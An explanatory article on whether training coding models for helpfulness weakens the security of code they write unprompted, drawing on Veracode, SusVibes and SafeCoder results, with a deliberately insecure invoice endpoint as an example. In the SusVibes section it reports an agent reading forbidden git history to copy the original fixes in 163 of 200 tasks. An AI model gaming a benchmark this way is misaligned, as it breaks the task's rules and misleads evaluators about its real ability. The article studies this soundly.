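# Does training coding models to be helpful make their code less secure when nobody asks for security?

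## What would it mean for a coding model to trade away security?

A coding model is a language model that writes and edits computer programs from descriptions in ordinary words. Newer products work as agents, which also open files, run commands and test their own output. Requests usually name only a feature. For example, someone might ask for a page that lists a customer's orders without saying that other customers should not be able to read it. Whether the code keeps them out then depends on what the model does unprompted, which depends on its training.

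After training coding models to predict text, developers train them to give answers people like and write code that passes tests. Neither goal explicitly includes protection against attackers, which raises the suspicion that models become more helpful at the expense of security. But "trading away security" can mean several things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

### How developers make a coding model

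Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. Developers gather enormous amounts of text and code and train the model to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Much of the code is whatever programmers have put online. Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model from March 2026, was trained on source code from the hosting site GitHub in 370 programming languages, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). Pretraining yields a base model, which only continues text. Given the top half of a file, it writes a likely bottom half, which is not necessarily a good one. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) describes next-token prediction as the core objective of this stage. This objective rewards the model for predicting whatever line came next in the file, even if that line is careless.

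Instruction tuning teaches the base model to answer requests by training it on example requests paired with good answers. The Qwen Team had an agent act as the user, run the code in each proposed answer, and filter out answers that did not work.

Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In the usual version, described in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for power engineers, people compare answers to the same request, and their choices are used to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a rater would prefer. Developers then use its scores to train the coding model. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the coding model on the comparisons themselves. Developers decide what counts as a better answer. The Qwen Team used a judging model with a checklist that included factual accuracy, usefulness and conversational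 style. According to *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex, a coding model from September 2025, to match human style and programmers' preferences about proposed code changes.

In test-based reinforcement learning, automatic tests replace the judge. The model writes code, a computer runs the tests on it, and the model earns a reward if the code passes. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), for example, a program earned 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. Such tests measure functional correctness, meaning whether the code does what the request describes. Many developers use both tests and judges. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes preferring automatic checks wherever a task has an objective answer and using a learned reward model for the rest.

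Not all developers follow this sequence exactly. Several current coding models go through another stage between pretraining and instruction tuning, which *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) calls midtraining. In this stage, the models train on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and transcripts of agents at work. Developers also order the later stages differently, and some leave one out.

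### An invoice and its owner

Suppose a business runs a web app where customers log in to see their invoices. A programmer there asks a coding model for "an endpoint that returns an invoice by its number". An endpoint is an address on the server that responds to requests. In this case, visiting `/invoices/1042` should return invoice 1042. Here are two answers in Python.

```python
# Answer A
@app.get("/invoices/<number>")
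@login_required
def get_invoice(number):
    row = db.execute(
        f"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = {number}"
    ).fetchone()
    return jsonify(dict(row))
```

```python
# Answer B
@app.get("/invoices/<number>")
@login_required
def get_invoice(number):
    if not (number.isascii() and number.isdigit() and len(number) <= 10):
        abort(400)                      # not a valid invoice number
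    row = db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ? AND owner_id = ?",
        (int(number), current_user.id),
    ).fetchone()
    if row is None:
        abort(404)                      # no such invoice for this customer
    return jsonify(dict(row))
```

The two versions would look the same in a demonstration, because the programmer would log in as a test customer and open that customer's invoice, which both versions return.

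Then a real customer changes 1042 to 1043 in the address bar. Answer A returns a stranger's invoice. The `@login_required` line doesn't prevent this, because it checks only whether the visitor has logged in, not whether the invoice is theirs. Answer B looks for an invoice that has this number and belongs to this customer, finds none, and returns a "not found" error.

Answer A also inserts text from the address directly into a database command, so a visitor can replace the number with SQL, the database's language, and the database will run it. Answer B prevents this by accepting only a short string of digits and passing the number to the database separately from the command. Fixing this flaw would not add the missing ownership check. MITRE's *CWE-639* includes an invoice lookup, in another programming language, that passes the number safely but still shows any invoice to any customer who requests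 it.

That entry belongs to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of software weakness, which the US research organisation MITRE hosts. Each type has a number, so the missing ownership check is CWE-639 and the flaw that lets a visitor run SQL is CWE-89. Researchers use these numbers to state which flaws they looked for, and a rate of "secure" code is hard to interpret without that list.

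The invoice flaw belongs to a common family of flaws. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and their Australian counterpart, traces a 2019 breach of more than 800 million personal financial files to this family. The agencies say these flaws persist because each use is different, which means no simple library or security function can prevent them. Whoever writes the endpoint has to know that invoices have owners and write the ownership check.

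The same difficulty limits automatic detection. Static analysis inspects code for flaws without running it. According to MITRE, a tool typically models how data moves through a program and looks for risky paths from a "source", where input enters, to a "sink", where it reaches something sensitive such as the operating system. The SQL hole in Answer A is a textbook example of such a path. The missing ownership check is harder to detect because nothing in those few lines shows that an invoice belongs to anyone. MITRE rates static analysis as highly effective for CWE-639, but adds that it finds "some instances".

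The ownership check is an implicit requirement, a property that the user would expect of the code but did not state. Requests to coding models contain many of these. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for the code editor Cursor, observes that real requests are often underspecified. The tasks that the team took from its own engineers' sessions have a median description length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks it examined. A secure default is a protective choice that the model makes even though the request does not mention security. Answer B contains two, the validation of the number and the ownership check. The invoice leaks when the user expects an ownership check but the model does not include one.

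### Three explanations for Answer A

Suppose a finished, widely used model writes Answer A. Where did the missing check go? There may never have been one to lose.

The insecure habit may be inherited from public code. On this explanation, the base model learned it from the many public endpoints like Answer A, and later training did not remove it. MITRE's *New to CWE* notes that developers with vastly different coding practices are all capable of introducing the same common types of weakness, so a model that learns from all of them will see those weaknesses often. Two observations would support this explanation. The base model should already omit the check about as often as the finished model does, and how often the finished model makes each kind of mistake should track how often programmers make it in public code. Pretraining a model without the careless examples and checking whether the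 habit disappears would be a stronger test.

The protective habit may instead have been *lost*, meaning that the base model wrote the ownership check reasonably often and some later stage of training made it rarer. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* calls the general idea an "instruction-tuning tax" on code tasks. Preference training or a reward could make the check rarer by favouring shorter answers, since Answer B is nearly twice as long as Answer A. The reward for Composer 2 took account of succinctness as well as correctness, but it also covered conformance to software engineering principles, which might well favour the check. We therefore can't tell from the training recipe alone whether the reward made the check rarer or more common.

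To show that training made a model's code less secure, researchers have to give the same requests to the base model and the trained model, and find that a smaller share of the trained model's answers contain the security check. Outsiders cannot run this comparison on most commercial models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the same point about invented references. Closed models come without a base model for comparison, so an outsider cannot separate the effect of later training from other differences between companies' models. Outsiders can run the comparison on open models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists several whose developers published a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each training stage. One of them, OLMo 3 7B, also has a version that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. If the check became rarer in that version,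 example answers from instruction tuning could not be the cause. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) comes with 380 checkpoints across six models.

Even then, a count of exploitable answers can rise after training merely because more of the answers work. A base model often writes code that does not run, and a broken endpoint cannot leak invoices. The comparison can also start too late. The Qwen Team mixed some instruction-following data into mid-training, and the K2 Team introduced agent transcripts at that stage. A "base" checkpoint from after mid-training may therefore already have some of an assistant's habits, and a comparison that starts there would miss any security lost earlier.

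Finally, the check may be *not taught*, meaning that training improved what it measured and left security unchanged. In the demonstration, this could happen if every test logs in as the invoice's owner, because Answers A and B would then earn the same reward and training wouldn't push the model towards either. The sign would be that functional correctness rises from checkpoint to checkpoint while the share of answers with the ownership check stays flat.

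A flat curve alone fits an inherited habit as well as it fits "not taught". The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns where the habit came from and the other why training did not remove it. Changing the training signal would show whether it matters. Adding a test that sends a malformed number should improve validation but leave the ownership check as rare as before. Adding a test that logs in as a second customer should make the ownership check more common. If neither test made any difference, that would be evidence against "not taught".

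Some model developers do train for security. The Qwen Team filtered part of its instruction-tuning data for security as well as functional correctness, and its reinforcement learning included tasks in which the model had to write secure code or repair vulnerable code. But those tasks asked for security, and the programmer who wants an invoice endpoint does not. A model could learn to write Answer B when asked for security and still write Answer A by default. Researchers test for this by adding a security reminder, an instruction to write secure code, to the request. If the model then writes Answer B, it was already able to do so without further training. This result doesn't show whether training removed the habit of writing secure code by default or never instilled it.

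The answer can also differ from flaw to flaw. A model might write insecure SQL because it learned from old tutorials, and might have stopped including ownership checks because training favored short answers. An average over many CWEs would hide this difference.

### Two senses of "trade"

A coding model trades away security only if it loses a secure habit it once had, and the same training pressure that causes the loss also produces a gain. For example, a reward for short, agreeable answers might make the model more popular and also remove the ownership check. A model that inherited an insecure habit had no protection to give up, and a model that was never taught the check kept whatever protection it started with. It would be damage, rather than a trade, if the check disappeared through an accident of training that benefited no one.

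In a weaker sense, closer to what economists call opportunity cost, trading away security means that developers put their limited computing power and attention into what users and tests can detect: features that work, tidy code, and clear explanations. Security may stay the same, or even improve a little, while everything else improves a lot. The useful measure here is the secure-and-correct rate, the share of all attempts that both pass the functional tests and lack the flaws tested for. In an invented example, 40 of 100 attempts work before training, and 20 of those are also secure. After training, 80 work, and 25 of those are also secure. The secure-and-correct rate has risen from 20% to 25%, so these figures don't show that the model gave up security overall. But the number of attempts that work and are insecure has risen from 20 to 55.

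Those 55 are the dangerous ones, because developers will repair an endpoint that crashes in the demonstration but deploy one that returns the right invoice. For this example to be a trade in the strict sense, the secure-and-correct rate would have had to fall, say to 10%, as the number of working answers rose. A developer who finds a strict trade has to identify the training pressure that removes the check and weaken it, which may make the model's answers longer or less popular. If the gap has widened only because nobody measured security, the developer can start measuring it without giving up any helpfulness.

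## How secure is the code that current models write when the request does not mention security?

Current models still leave out many security protections that the request doesn't mention, although the best models do so less than they did a year ago. How often this happens depends heavily on the test. In October 2026, the two best models avoided the security flaw being tested in 73% of a set of short exercises. On a harder test, in which agents add features to real software projects, the best agents wrote code that was both working and secure in about 37% of attempts. Neither figure is an estimate of how much everyday AI-written code is safe, because both tests consist of tasks in which a security mistake is easy to make.

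### Filling in one function

The short exercises come from Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding security flaws and has published results since July 2025. Its *GenAI Code Security Report* (July 2026) describes 80 tasks, each a single function in Java, JavaScript, C# or Python. Veracode removes part of the function and leaves a comment describing what the missing code should do. It then gives the model the function and asks it to fill the gap, without mentioning security.

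Veracode built each task around one of four flaws, with five tasks for each flaw in each language. Each task has at least one safe way and at least one unsafe way to fill the gap in the code. Veracode compiles the answer and runs its own static analysis tool on it, and the model passes if the tool does not find the flaw. The pass rate measures only secure defaults, because Veracode does not check whether the function does its job. A model could avoid SQL injection by never querying the database, for example, though Veracode checked a small sample by hand and found almost no such cases.

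The average was 55% in the first report, 55% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), and 56% in July. Over the series of reports, the models went from often writing code that did not compile to almost always writing code that did. On 29 October, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%, which it called the first meaningful gain since 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first place at 73%.

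The 73% that Veracode presented as a record is one point above the 72% that GPT-5 Mini scored the year before, a result Veracode noted in its July report. On a test of 80 tasks, one point is less than one task. Veracode gave the previous high as 68%, but that was only the best score in July, by GPT-5.5. The rise in the average is more interesting than the record, but it also needs some care because Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October. Vonk (2026) points out in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that some of the gain may come from stronger models joining the list.

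Pass rates differ far more between flaws than between models:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure cryptographic algorithm (CWE-327) | The program protects data with a method that attackers can break | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | A visitor's text runs as a database command | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | A visitor's text runs as code in other people's browsers | 15% | 15% | 18% |
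| Log injection (CWE-117) | A visitor's text forges entries in the program's log | 13% | 12% | 13% |

Only the rate for cross-site scripting changed noticeably between July and October, and a three-point rise in one of four rates cannot raise the overall average by six points. Vonk also noticed that the 18 models' October scores do average 62%, but the rates for the four flaws average only 50%, and he could not reconcile the two.

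The July report has the same mismatch. Its headline average is 56%, but its averages by model size are 53% for large models and 51% for both medium and small ones. No mixture of those three groups can average 56%, so the breakdowns must include models that the headline average leaves out, most likely the hundred or more that Veracode had tested in earlier rounds.

If Veracode calculated October's breakdowns in the same way, they average the newer models with the older ones, and the newer models' gain on cross-site scripting is larger than it looks. For example, if adding 18 new models to 100 older ones raised the average from 15% to 18%, the new models would have averaged about 33%. The same arithmetic gives them only about 14% on log injection. So the newest models may have improved on cross-site scripting, though they would still fail about two times in three, and may have barely improved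 on log injection.

### Why SQL injection scores high and cross-site scripting low

Veracode attributes the difference to what the model has to know. Answer B prevents SQL injection by passing the value separately from the command. This is safe no matter who supplied the value, so a model can learn to do it every time. A model can learn to choose a modern encryption algorithm in much the same way.

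Preventing cross-site scripting often requires more information. The usual remedy is to escape the text, which means replacing characters such as `<` with codes that the browser displays but does not run. Whether text needs escaping depends on where it came from and what other code has already done to it. If two functions escape the same name, the reader sees stray codes in it. Veracode's exercises give the model one function without the rest of the program. Veracode also varied the variable names so that they would not always reveal which variables held a visitor's text, and it acknowledges that a model may be unable to tell. Part of the low score therefore reflects missing information. A cautious programmer in that position could escape the text anyway or leave a warning, but the models usually treat the text as harmless.

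In July, Veracode called this an architectural limitation that more training data would not solve. The October results make that doubtful for cross-site scripting. Vonk argues that this flaw often has a simple local fix. In JavaScript, for example, a programmer can put text on a page with `textContent`, which treats it as plain text, instead of `innerHTML`, which lets it act as code. Many modern frameworks escape text automatically, so the safe version appears often in recent training code. Log injection has no equally standard safe function, and the programmer has to follow the data through the application. This account fits the October results better than the view that more training data would fix neither flaw. It is also compatible with a comment Vonk cites from Veracode co-founder Chris Wysopal, who said the gain does not yet prove that models can follow where a user's input goes.

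SQL injection is one of the flaws that models avoid best, which is hard to explain if they simply inherit their habits from public code. Veracode's spring update argues that models learn the patterns they see most often, and that public code contains thousands of database queries built by joining pieces of text, with far fewer safe ones. If frequency alone explained the results, SQL injection should be one of the models' worst flaws. Either safe queries are more common in the training data than Veracode supposes, or something else, such as the many published warnings about SQL injection or a later stage of training, has taught models to prefer them.

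The Java results fit better with the theory that models inherit insecure patterns from their training data. Models passed only 30% of the Java tasks in July, against 57% to 63% in the other three languages, and many of them do badly in Java even on SQL injection. Veracode hypothesizes that this is because public repositories contain a lot of Java written before modern security frameworks existed. Nobody has tested this by retraining a model without the old code.

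In the July report, models specialised for coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%. This small gap suggests that training for coding does not badly damage secure defaults, but the evidence is weak because the models come from different companies. Models that reason step by step before answering averaged 56%, against 51% for the others.

Veracode's test does not cover the missing ownership check from the invoice example. The company chose flaws that a model could avoid without knowing the application. It left out path manipulation, in which a visitor tricks a program into opening the wrong file, because only someone who knows the application can say which files are legitimate. An ownership check also requires knowledge of the application, so a model could score 100% on Veracode's tasks and still write code that shows every invoice to every customer.

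### Adding a feature to a real project

The SusVibes benchmark is closer to how people now use coding agents. Zhao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 200 tasks in 108 open-source Python projects, covering 77 types of weakness. According to *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026), they started each task with a vulnerability that a project had fixed, removed the affected feature, and generated a description of it in ordinary language. The agent gets the description and the rest of the project, and has one attempt to rebuild the feature. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and a hidden set checks whether it is secure.

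In the original study, the agent tool SWE-agent, running the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4, produced a working feature in 61% of attempts. The feature was both working and secure in only 10.5% of attempts.

Endor Labs, another company that sells security products, runs the Agent Security League, a public leaderboard that tests commercial agents on SusVibes. It publishes the share of all attempts that work (FuncPass) and the share that are both working and secure (SecPass). When Compagna launched the leaderboard in April 2026, he wrote that about 83% of the code from the best agents contained vulnerabilities. The best SecPass at the time was 17.3%, for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The 83% appears to be the remainder, which also includes code that didn't work, whether or not it was vulnerable.

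That remainder includes code that did not work. GPT-5.4 had a functional rate of 62.6%, so in 1,000 attempts it would produce 626 working features. Of these, 173 would also pass the security tests, leaving 453 that work but are insecure. The share of working code that is flawed is 453 divided by 626, or 72%. The other 374 attempts fail the functional tests. In general:

share of working code that is flawed = 1 − (secure-and-correct rate ÷ functional rate)

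The last column of this table applies the formula to results from the past year.

| When | Tool and model | Working | Working and secure | Share of working code that is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.0% | 10.5% | 83% |
| March 2026 | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 91% |
| March 2026 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% | 72% |
| April 2026 | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.1% | 22.9% | 75% |
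| September 2026 | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| September 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% |
| November 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 43% |

Compagna's April conclusion that agents were getting much better at writing working code but not at writing safe code is out of date. It was reasonable at the time, because Claude Opus 4.6 produced far more working features than Claude Sonnet 4 had, while a slightly smaller share of its attempts were secure. But two days later, *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records* (Haynes, 2026) reported the first secure-and-correct rate above 20%. In September, Compagna (2026) reported 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 20.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same tool.

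The best secure-and-correct rate on this benchmark has roughly doubled since the spring, which is evidence against a strict trade-off between helpfulness and security from one generation of models to the next. One stage of training may still remove secure habits that another stage more than replaces, but comparing finished models cannot reveal this. More than half of the working code from the September leaders still has security flaws.

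Differences of a few points on the leaderboard mean little. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives Fable 5.1 a secure-and-correct rate of 37.4%, while Compagna, writing on the same day, gives 36.9%. A later version of the Endor Labs leaderboard lists 11.2% for Opus 4.6 in Cursor, while the April version lists 7.8% for an entry with the same date. Revisions of this size cannot explain the rise from 17% to 37%.

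Agents have also copied the answers. The projects in SusVibes come with their git history, a record of every past change, which includes the original security fix. The instructions forbid agents to look at the history, but SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 used it in 163 of the 200 tasks, according to Compagna. Endor Labs now inspects what each agent did and gives no credit for solutions taken from the history.

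Memorization is harder to prevent or detect, because the projects are public and a model may have seen the fix during pretraining. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports removing 63 solutions because the model had recalled the project's own fix. The removals probably account for much of the apparent fall in working code from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. They also make the 43% in the table's last row hard to compare with the rows above it. Any recalled fixes that Endor Labs missed would make a model look more secure than it is.

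The tool a model runs in also makes a difference. Endor Labs ran GPT-5.5 in two tools in the same week. In Cursor, 87.2% of attempts worked and 23.5% were also secure, compared with 61.5% and 20.1% in Codex. Cursor did better on both published measures, but it also produced more features that worked and were insecure, about 64 per 100 attempts against 41 in Codex. A team that reviews every change carefully might still prefer Cursor, but a team that ships whatever passes its tests would end up with more vulnerabilities than if it used Codex.

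### Does the model know better?

A July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report had similar results and also looked at why the protection was missing. Checkmarx, which also sells application security products, paid for the study and says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the results. Kabanov tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 tasks from SusVibes and from CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short pieces of code.

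The four models wrote working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to expose, so between two thirds and three quarters of the working answers contained that flaw. In one of the tests, the model with the most working answers ranked last on security.

Kabanov then added a reminder to follow security best practice, which raised the share of solutions that were both secure and correct by only 1 to 8 percentage points on the tasks set in real projects. When Zhao and colleagues built SusVibes, they also found that adding hints about the vulnerability to the feature request did not solve the problem. Asking the models to reason harder did not improve security either, and it halved the number of working solutions.

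More structured instructions helped more. When Kabanov had the models first write a threat model, an account of how an attacker might abuse the feature, the secure-and-correct rate rose to between 43% and 49%. A separate security review of the finished code brought it to between 47% and 56%, but the extra steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

In several cases that Kabanov examined, the model named the right defence in its planning notes and then wrote code without it. Models could also often identify the defence when he asked them directly, so ignorance of security cannot explain all of the missing protection. A model may learn about a defence from textbooks and vulnerability reports without learning to include it when building an ordinary feature. These findings fit the "not taught" explanation, but they would also fit a model that once had the habit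 of including defences and lost it.

### Why the figures differ so much

GPT-5.5 appears in both series, so its results help show how much the scores depend on the tests. It passed 68% of Veracode's tasks in July, while in the Agent Security League, its solutions in Cursor were both secure and correct 23.5% of the time.

The denominators explain only a little of this gap. Veracode counts secure answers whether or not they work, while the League counts only answers that are both secure and working. Among the features that worked in Cursor, 27% were secure, still far below 68%.

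Most of the gap must come from differences in the tasks and in how each test detects flaws. Half of Veracode's tasks concern SQL injection and cryptography, where models usually pass. The average pass rate would be about 85% if the test covered only those two flaws, and about 14% if it covered only cross-site scripting and log injection. The headline figure therefore depends partly on Veracode's decision to weight the four flaws equally.

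SusVibes covers a much wider range of flaws and selects its tasks more harshly, because every task comes from a feature that a real project once implemented with a vulnerability. The original vulnerable versions would therefore all score zero on the security tests. A model that scores 37% has avoided some mistakes that humans made, and is not necessarily worse than a human programmer. A fair comparison would require giving the same descriptions to programmers who had not seen the projects.

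The studies also detect flaws differently. Static analysis can flag safe code and miss unsafe code. Veracode picked flaws that its tool detects accurately, but the tool does not account for which path a program follows when it runs. Suppose Answer A rejected everything except digits and then inserted the number directly into the database command. No visitor could exploit it, but such a tool might still report SQL injection. SusVibes runs the code against security tests, which gives more direct evidence that a flaw is present. But those tests target the project's known vulnerability, and a feature that passes them can contain a different one.

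Neither test shows how often ordinary requests lead to insecure code, because that also depends on how many of those requests give the model a chance to make a security mistake. If one in ten did (an invented figure), a model that failed on 38% of those would put a flaw in about 4% of all its answers. The true share will vary a lot between, say, a script that renames photographs and a web app that handles payments.

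All three companies behind these figures benefit when people worry about AI-written code. According to Vonk, Veracode's October post concludes that a mid-priced model combined with its scanner beats a top model without one. This commercial interest is a reason to check the arithmetic, but it does not make the results wrong. SusVibes, which was built by university researchers, found low security rates before Endor Labs started its leaderboard, and Endor Labs got broadly similar numbers when it repeated some of the SusVibes runs. Veracode and Endor Labs have also both published large improvements. The commercial interest is easier to see in how the companies present their results. For example, when 17.3% of the code was both secure and correct, Endor Labs claimed that 83% was vulnerable, which counts all incorrect code as vulnerable.

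## Are trained models less secure than the base models they came from?

Ordinary instruction tuning does not seem to make code less secure. In the most direct comparison available, six small models from 2023 wrote slightly more secure code after tuning. But nobody appears to have published the same comparison for preference training or test-based reinforcement learning, the two stages where there is most reason to suspect that training makes code less secure.

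### What base models have to lose

Training can remove a habit of writing secure code only if the base model has one. Melo, Reis and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?*, report what looks like strong evidence that base models have very little of this habit. They collected 2,516 pairs of code passages from before and after security fixes in open-source projects. They then calculated the probability that six base models, released between 2023 and 2025, assign to each passage. They concluded that the models lean towards the vulnerable version in about 92% of cases.

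That figure combines three measures. Total log-probability reflects how likely the model is to write exactly that passage. Perplexity uses the average per token, so it reflects how surprising a typical token is. Entropy reflects how uncertain the model is about each next token. Melo and colleagues counted a pair towards the 92% if any one of these favoured the vulnerable version, which is a low bar. Three fair coins tossed together show at least one tail 87.5% of the time. (Chance would give a somewhat lower figure here, because perplexity and entropy tend to agree.)

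Taken separately, the measures point in different directions. Total log-probability favours the vulnerable version in about 85% of pairs, while perplexity and entropy each favour the patched version in about 75%. The 92% therefore depends mostly on total log-probability, which penalises length:

log P(passage) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + … + log P(token N | all earlier tokens)

Probabilities are below 1, so their logarithms are negative, and each extra token lowers a passage's total log probability. Security fixes usually add code. The patched passages were 71 to 136 tokens longer on average than the vulnerable ones, depending on how each model divides text into tokens. Suppose a vulnerable passage has 200 tokens and a perplexity of 5, meaning that the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing each token from five equally likely options. A patched passage of 271 tokens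 would need a perplexity of about 3.3 to get the same total.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the total is sensitive to length, but argue that length does not explain their result. They point out that the number of added tokens barely predicts which version gets the higher total (for CodeLlama-7B, the correlation is −0.078), so longer patches do hardly worse than shorter ones. But if a few extra tokens are usually enough to decide the comparison, a hundred more will make no difference, and the correlation will be close to zero even though length decides most pairs. Perplexity controls for length more directly by averaging over tokens, and it reverses the result. That doesn't show that base models favour secure code, since longer passages tend to repeat names, which makes their average token easier to predict.

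One pair in the paper allows a fairer comparison because its two versions are about equally long. The fix, in the Python numerical library NumPy, moved an existing size check above the code it protects. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B gives the vulnerable order about 136 times the probability of the safe one. Repeating the analysis on all the pairs of equal length would be much more informative than the 92% figure.

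Even a fair comparison of totals would not show how often a model writes insecure code. A model that always picks the most probable next token does not necessarily produce the version with the higher total, although Melo and colleagues argue that it will. It rules out at least one version at the first token where the two differ, and the probabilities of later tokens do not affect that choice. There are also many ways to write a secure version, and the total covers only the one that the project chose. Answer B in the invoice example checks the owner inside the database query, but a model could equally well fetch the invoice and check its owner on the next line.

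The SQL injection results show that a model's totals can differ widely from its behaviour. CodeLlama-13B gave the patched code a higher total in only 14% of the SQL injection pairs, one of its worst results. But in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the instruction-tuned version of the same model completed 18 programs in which it could have made this mistake, and avoided it in all 18. Tuning might explain part of the difference, but no measured effect of ordinary tuning is nearly that large.

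### Six models before and after tuning

In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) had six base models write code and measured how often it was secure. They then tuned two versions of each model, one on ordinary examples of requests and answers, and the other on the same examples plus some about security, a method they call SafeCoder.

Their test has 60 programming scenarios, each with an opportunity to introduce a particular flaw. They sampled 100 programs per scenario, discarded those that did not parse or compile, and checked the rest with CodeQL, a static analysis tool. The table gives the percentage of the checked programs that were free of the flaw, and the percentage of problems that each model solved on the first attempt in HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python exercises.

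| Model | Secure: base | Secure: ordinary tuning | Secure: with security data | HumanEval: base | HumanEval: ordinary tuning | HumanEval: with security data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6 | 62.9 | 92.1 | 14.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3 | 68.3 | 93.0 | 21.2 | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0 | 66.6 | 91.2 | 28.6 | 36.8 | 35.9 |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 67.1 | 69.9 | 90.9 | 51.2 | 48.3 | 46.1 |
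| Llama2-7B | 55.8 | 59.2 | 89.2 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5 | 63.1 | 89.6 | 27.2 | 35.2 | 33.7 |

After ordinary tuning, all six models scored higher on security than their base models, by 3 to 10 points. The four that also improved on HumanEval gained 7 to 10 points in security, and the other two gained about 3. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but a trade-off between coding ability and security would produce the opposite result.

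The rise may be partly due to the source of the ordinary examples. For the three general-purpose models, He and colleagues used 18,000 conversations between real users and assistants made by OpenAI and Anthropic. The small models were therefore trained to imitate commercial assistants, and may have copied some of their secure coding practices. Tuning on answers from careless human programmers might have had a different effect.

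The security percentages also don't account for whether a program works, so the number of working but insecure programs may have risen even as the percentage with the flaw fell. HumanEval scores can't show whether this happened because the benchmark uses different problems.

The security data had a much larger effect, raising the average from 65% after ordinary tuning to 91% with only 1,268 examples. Each example has a request and two programs that fulfil it, one secure and one vulnerable. To find new pairs, He and colleagues searched 145 million changes to public projects for likely security fixes and kept 465 after using CodeQL to confirm that each one removed a flaw. The rest came from an earlier dataset. They told GPT-4 to write the requests for the new pairs without mentioning security, so the examples teach a model to write secure code without being reminded.

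In one pair, the request is for a function that generates an encryption key. The secure program makes a key of 2,048 bits and the vulnerable one makes a key of 1,024 bits, which is too short. Everything else is identical. Ordinary tuning on the secure program would spend most of its effort on the identical parts. SafeCoder instead applies a mask, *m*, which is 1 for tokens that differ between the programs and 0 for all others. It then minimises two quantities:

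loss on the secure program = −Σ *m* · log P(token)

loss on the vulnerable program = −Σ *m* · log(1 − P(token))

P(token) is the probability that the model gives to a token, given the request and the preceding code. Minimising the first loss makes "2048" more likely at that point in the program, and minimising the second makes "1024" less likely. Without the mask, StarCoder-1B's security rate was 80% instead of 92%. Without the loss on vulnerable programs, it was 87%.

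The improvement hardly extended to types of flaw absent from the security data. He and colleagues tested four of the models on such flaws, and the average was 58% without SafeCoder and 60% with it. Mistral-7B gained about 10 points, but StarCoder-1B lost 4. The models seem to have learned particular safe patterns rather than how to protect programs in general. The researchers also used CodeQL both to select their new training pairs and to grade the results, so some of the gain may come from learning to pass CodeQL's checks rather than from writing safer code.

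These results support the "not taught" explanation. Ordinary tuning changed security little, while a small amount of relevant training improved it a lot, but only for the flaws it covered. These results are limited, though, because the models had at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than leading models, and were tuned only to imitate example answers, without comparisons between answers or rewards. SafeCoder may also be harder to add after instruction tuning, since *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) reports that doing so made models worse at writing working code.

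### Fine-tuning that lowered security scores

Two other experiments seem to contradict He and colleagues. In one, Mou and colleagues took a version of Llama 2 7B already tuned for conversation and trained it on CodeAlpaca, an ordinary set of coding requests and answers. Its HumanEval score rose from 14.5% to 20.3%. On their own test, which has 324 programs to complete, its share of secure completions fell from 56% to 48%. Its success rate at repairing flawed code also fell, from 43% to 6%.

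The training appeared to trade security for helpfulness on Mou and colleagues' own test, but it raised the model's score on CyberSecEval from 23% to 29%. They graded their own test with another language model, which agreed with human experts on only about three quarters of the programs checked. The experiment started from a conversational model, so it can't show what the base model would have done. It does show that ordinary coding examples can lower security on some tests, which Mou and colleagues attribute to examples that nobody had reviewed for security.

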